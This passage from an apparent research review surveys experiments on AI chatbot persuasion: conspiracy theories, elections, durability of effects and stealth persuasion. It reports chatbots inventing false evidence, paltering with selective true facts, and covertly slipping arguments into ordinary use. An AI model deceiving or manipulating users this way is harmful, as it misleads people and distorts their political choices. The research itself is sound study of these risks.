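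The result is surprising because two OpenAI models had benefited most from the same prompt in the UK study. To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations on ten strategies, such as praising the listener or citing sources and numbers. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable association with persuasion. Urging the listener to act, for instance by signing a petition, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often without the information prompt. That might explain its success, but a chatbot may also suggest a petition because the listener has already been persuaded.

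The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. A rating of how prominently a chatbot cites sources doesn't measure how many claims it makes, because a chatbot can make many claims without citing anything. The benchmark also covered two issues, while the UK study covered 707. Still, the benchmark gives a good reason not to assume the information prompt works on every model. Where a plain instruction persuades better, a campaign has no reason to use a prompt that made earlier models less accurate.

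### Persuading with true claims only

If listeners respond to the number of claims and not to their truth, a chatbot that makes only true claims should still persuade, as long as enough true claims support its side. Experiments on conspiracy theories test this in extreme cases, because the evidence about those theories usually strongly favors one side.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had chatbots answer conspiracy believers with evidence. Their belief fell, although many psychologists had held that people believe such theories because they want to. According to MIT Sloan, Pennycook concludes that "evidence matters much more than we thought it did", provided it addresses what the person actually believes. The ADL, a US organisation that combats antisemitism, cites later experiments in which factual content accounted for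 most of the effect and the method also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

The same researchers warned that a chatbot might also talk people into conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief from before to after the conversation in the first three experiments, on a scale from 0 to 100. There was no control group, because earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who discussed something else. In the table, "false" means a score below 40 out of 100 in an automated fact-check, a stricter definition than in the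 UK study.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | False claims | Arguing against it | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, true claims only | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was allowed to invent evidence, and it was about as persuasive when promoting theories as when rebutting them. People even rated its arguments as stronger when it was promoting a theory. In the third experiment, its instructions were to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". This made little or no difference to how well it rebutted theories, since the change from the earlier experiments could be due to chance, but it reduced the effect of promoting them by more than 60%.

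Part of that loss came from chatbots that changed sides. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the truth-bound chatbot did not try to, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. For the overall average to be 4.6, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest:

0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

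Of the roughly 7 points that the rule took away, about 4 came from weaker arguments and about 3 from changing sides. This split is rough because the experiments recruited their participants separately.

Most political questions lie between these extremes, because both sides of a dispute over rent control, for example, have true things to say. The UK results allow a guess at how much persuasion would be lost by being accurate on such questions. Assuming each claim added 0.30 points, the most persuasive chatbots would have lost about 2 of their 15.9 points by leaving out their 6.8 inaccurate claims. They might have lost less by replacing those claims with true ones. But a chatbot may not comply when told to be accurate, as Vargiu and Nai noted of the election experiments, where inaccurate claims were also more common for some candidates than for others.

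A chatbot can mislead people even when it is told to make only true claims. Under that rule, GPT-4o still raised belief in theories that were mostly false, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. This is called paltering. It can be very effective, and a fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find little wrong. In the two experiments without the rule, Costello and colleagues found that the chatbot raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

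People were more careful about what they shared than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 points, although both models had raised belief by more than 20. False beliefs were also easy to reverse, as a second conversation that corrected the chatbot's claims left people believing less in the theory than they had at the start.

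The fourth experiment used models with their standard safeguards and again gave them permission to invent evidence. When Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted a theory, more than 80% of their claims were false. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 41%, yet it raised belief the most, by 23.2 points. When instructed to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief fell by 14.0 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists an instruction to mislead, but of the four companies' models in this experiment, only GPT-5.2 did so.

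## Whether the effects reach voters, and whether they favour expert opinion

Chatbots may easily sway people on policy questions, where many have no settled view, but most voters already have firm opinions of the candidates in a national election. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change those opinions in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The team ran similar experiments on Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre before the 2025 Canadian federal election, and on Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki before the 2025 Polish presidential election.

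Participants first rated their preference from 0 (strongly for one candidate) to 100 (strongly for the other). They then named the issue that mattered most to them and explained their view of it. Half of the Americans chose a personal quality, such as integrity, instead of an issue. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which was given their answers and told to be respectful and fact-based.

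| Election | People | Gap in preference between the two chatbots' groups (points) | Same gap when the chatbots could not use facts | How much lower the right-wing candidate's chatbot scored for accuracy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested | 22.5 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 6.3 |

These experiments had no neutral control group. Each gap is the difference between people who talked to one side's chatbot and people who talked to the other's, so it combines two effects in opposite directions. If the two effects were equal in size, a single chatbot moved people by about 5 points in Canada and Poland and about 1.4 points in the United States. Vargiu and Nai put the US effect at 2–3 points toward the chatbot's candidate, which is closer to the whole gap.

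The chatbots moved opponents of their candidate more than supporters, partly because many supporters were already at the end of the scale. In the United States, the gap was somewhat larger among Trump's supporters than among Harris's. In Canada and Poland, the share of initial non-supporters who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 10 percentage points, according to the authors' replies in the *Peer Review File*.

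The same team ran an experiment on a less familiar question with 501 people in Massachusetts, which was about to vote on legalising psychedelic drugs. This experiment did have a control group, whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Among strong opponents of legalisation, a chatbot arguing for it raised support by 14.8 points. Among strong supporters, a chatbot arguing against it lowered support by 5.6 points. Among people in between, support ended up 22.7 points higher in those who heard the case for legalisation than in those who heard the case against.

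Lin and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the small US effect. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and a two-party contest may leave less room for movement. The US chatbot also had to try both to win opponents over to its candidate and to discourage them from voting. Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the paper, had pointed out that this could send a mixed message.

### Compared with advertisements

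Vargiu and Nai estimate that advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The most comparable US figures for chatbots are changes in stated vote intentions. After the conversation, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to her chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among people who talked to his. Both effects are larger than the estimate for advertising, but they were measured a few minutes after the conversation, when an effect is easiest to find. While revising the paper, the researchers wrote that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US election. The Canadian and Polish effects were several times larger, but the candidates there were less familiar, so advertisements might also have had a larger effect.

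### Barring the chatbot from using facts

In Canada and Poland, some chatbots had instructions not to use facts or evidence. They relied on metaphors instead, such as comparing Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters. The instruction removed more than half of the gap in Canada and more than three quarters of it in Poland. Without facts, Nawrocki's chatbot had no detectable effect overall, but it moved his own supporters 3.3 points toward his opponent.

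This is stronger evidence than a correlation between facts and persuasion, because the software assigned the instructions at random. But the instructions also banned critical thinking, counterevidence and "reason-based persuasion strategies", which one referee called "extremely lobotomizing". The experiment therefore shows that facts and reasoning together made the chatbots persuasive, but not how much each contributed.

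The Polish experiment also tested a chatbot that ignored the participant's concerns and one that received no advice on how to persuade. Neither was significantly less persuasive than the standard version. A campaign would apparently not need a carefully written prompt.

### Less accurate for right-wing candidates

In all three countries, the chatbot for the right-wing candidate made less accurate claims. The difference was very large for Trump, modest for Nawrocki and almost nothing for Poilievre, so the shared direction is a little misleading. The team also had 12 other models write opening replies to the American participants, and again found lower accuracy for Trump.

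The researchers attribute this to models reproducing patterns in their training text, since studies of social media have found that right-leaning users share more inaccurate information. The researchers did not test this explanation. The tiny Canadian gap suggests that the particular candidate matters more than whether the candidate is on the left or the right.

An AI fact-checker produced these scores, and it penalised one-sidedness as well as falsehood. It gave 25 out of 100 to a passage crediting Trump's policies with economic growth, partly because the passage left out growth that began under Barack Obama. Still, when about 800 Democrats and Republicans reviewed a sample of 80 verdicts, their average rating favoured the fact-checker on every one. Trump's chatbot was less accurate than Harris's but no more persuasive.

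### How much is left after a month

To help a campaign, an effect has to last until people vote. Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again after an average of 41 days, and 84% responded. They report that about a third of the effect remained, based on comparing each person's initial change with their change at follow-up. On average, someone who had moved 10 points immediately after the conversation was still 3.4 points from where they started.

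The method has more statistical power than comparing the two groups again, but it counts all movement between the first two ratings, including any that the chatbot did not cause. The direct comparison gave a similar but much less certain estimate. At follow-up, the gap in candidate preference was 26% of its original size, or about 0.75 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The US data are therefore compatible with either a third of the effect lasting or none of it.

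Better evidence comes from policy issues, where the initial effects were larger. In the UK study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. In the 2026 contest with expert humans, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, about 15% of the original. These are different experiments, so they can't be combined to give a single rate of decline, but they suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a little of it lasts much longer. A campaign would do best to hold its conversations shortly before the vote, when rival campaigns are also competing hardest for attention.

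### Opinions and actions

Lin and colleagues debriefed participants before the election to avoid influencing real votes, so they could measure only what people said they would do. Americans who talked to their own candidate's chatbot rated themselves 2 to 3 points more likely to vote. The attempt to discourage the opposing candidate's supporters from voting had no detectable effect, although the chatbot could tell them that a single vote makes no difference or that abstaining is a form of protest.

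In an experiment released in April 2026, conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on signing did not correlate with the effects on attitudes.

The petition result suggests that a chatbot can get people to act, but that the opinion scale is a poor guide to how much. This weakens the case of people who fear AI persuasion, who tend to treat a 10-point change in opinion as a sign of what voters will do, and of sceptics, who reply that giving a researcher an opinion takes little commitment. Signing a petition takes only a few seconds, though, and the chatbot is there to ask for it. Voting takes more effort and comes days or weeks later, so the 19.7-point result is weak evidence about turnout.

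### Campaigns still need a reply

Lin and colleagues share Simon's doubt about attention. They expect that getting voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot will be "a major challenge", particularly with supporters of the other side, whose views the chatbots shifted most. They also found larger effects among people who trust AI and smaller ones among people heavily involved in politics.

Participants may also have been less guarded than real voters, who know that a message from the Trump or Harris campaign is meant to win their vote. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but according to the paper's supplement, the researchers described the AI to them as neutral and non-judgemental.

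In the 2026 US midterms, few voters replied to the texts that campaigns sent with AI, which limits how many votes such texts can win. Suppose a campaign texts 10,000 voters, and 200 of them reply and complete a conversation. If support for its candidate among those 200 rises by 2 percentage points, as it did for Harris in the US experiment, the campaign gains four votes. At the Canadian rates of 5 to 7 points, it would gain 10 to 14, before any fading of the effect.

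A gain that small would be undetectable in the election results, which is one reason the results cannot be used to tell whether AI persuasion works. Even a much larger gain would be hard to identify, because the economy, the candidates and ordinary campaigning also affect the results, and no comparable electorate voted without AI. If both parties used chatbots equally well, their effects might cancel out. Tadepalli did not find much AI persuasion in the midterms. This is good evidence that campaigns did not yet rely on it, but weaker evidence about how chatbots affected voters who consulted them on their own.

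### Arguments slipped into ordinary use

Stealth persuasion does not require anyone to answer a text message. In an eight-week field experiment with 3,160 people, released in November 2026, it moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much.

On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier example of free buses, these effects would be about 0.9 and 9 points. The overt effect is close to what the laboratory experiments found on policy issues. The much smaller stealth effect is the new finding, and it suggests that shifting a population's views without people noticing would be hard.

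This result also weakens the hope that chatbots will draw the public toward expert opinion. If deliberately inserted arguments hardly moved people over eight weeks, incidental remarks from a chatbot that isn't trying to persuade should move them even less. On this evidence, people who mainly use chatbots for tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets are unlikely to be manipulated en masse or to drift toward expert opinion.

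This inference has two limits. A very small effect can matter if it reaches nearly everyone. If opinions followed a bell curve centred on the midpoint, the share of people that stealth persuasion carried across it would be roughly the shift multiplied by the height of the curve at its centre:

0.034 × 0.4 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4% of people

That would be enough to swing a close referendum. Fewer people would switch sides in a contest like Harris against Trump, where many strongly favour one candidate. An operator would also need to control a chatbot that most voters use, and to go undetected for weeks.

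The other, more important limit is that the weak stealth result doesn't cover people who ask a chatbot directly whom to vote for, or whether a policy would work. These users have chosen to discuss politics, so their conversations are much closer to the overt condition, where the effect was ten times larger. In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Luettgau and colleagues found that about 13% of eligible UK voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election.

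### Where chatbots lead people who ask

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose which side the chatbot argued, so the results cannot show where users' views would end up without that instruction. Testing whether chatbots favour expert opinion requires conversations in which nobody has assigned the chatbot a side, and an independent standard for judging the direction of any change.

*DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls as its standard. In these polls, a cross-section of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. The change in their answers indicates what people come to think once they have had time and information. In its experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with chatbots. The proposals that gained support after these conversations tended to be the ones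 that had gained support in the deliberative polls.

This is the most encouraging result for Williams, because the chatbots had a substantial influence, broadly in the direction of informed opinion. But informed opinion can differ from expert opinion, since a deliberating public may listen to economists' arguments about rent control and still want it. The result is also a tendency across many proposals, so chatbots may still move people away from informed opinion on some of them. And the measure of informed opinion depends on the balance of the briefing material, which may share a slant with the text that the models learned from.

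Luettgau and colleagues studied knowledge, where right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart. In randomised trials, talking with a chatbot made people more likely to believe true political statements and less likely to believe false ones. Searching the internet had an equally large effect.

That equality between chatbots and search engines counts against the fear that people who ask chatbots about politics will come away misinformed, at least when nobody has told the chatbot to mislead them. But a voter who switches from a search engine to a chatbot does not become more accurate, so the switch alone would not bring the public closer to the experts. Williams's prediction of convergence holds only if chatbots replace something worse, such as an hour of political posts on social media, or answer questions that people would never have looked up.
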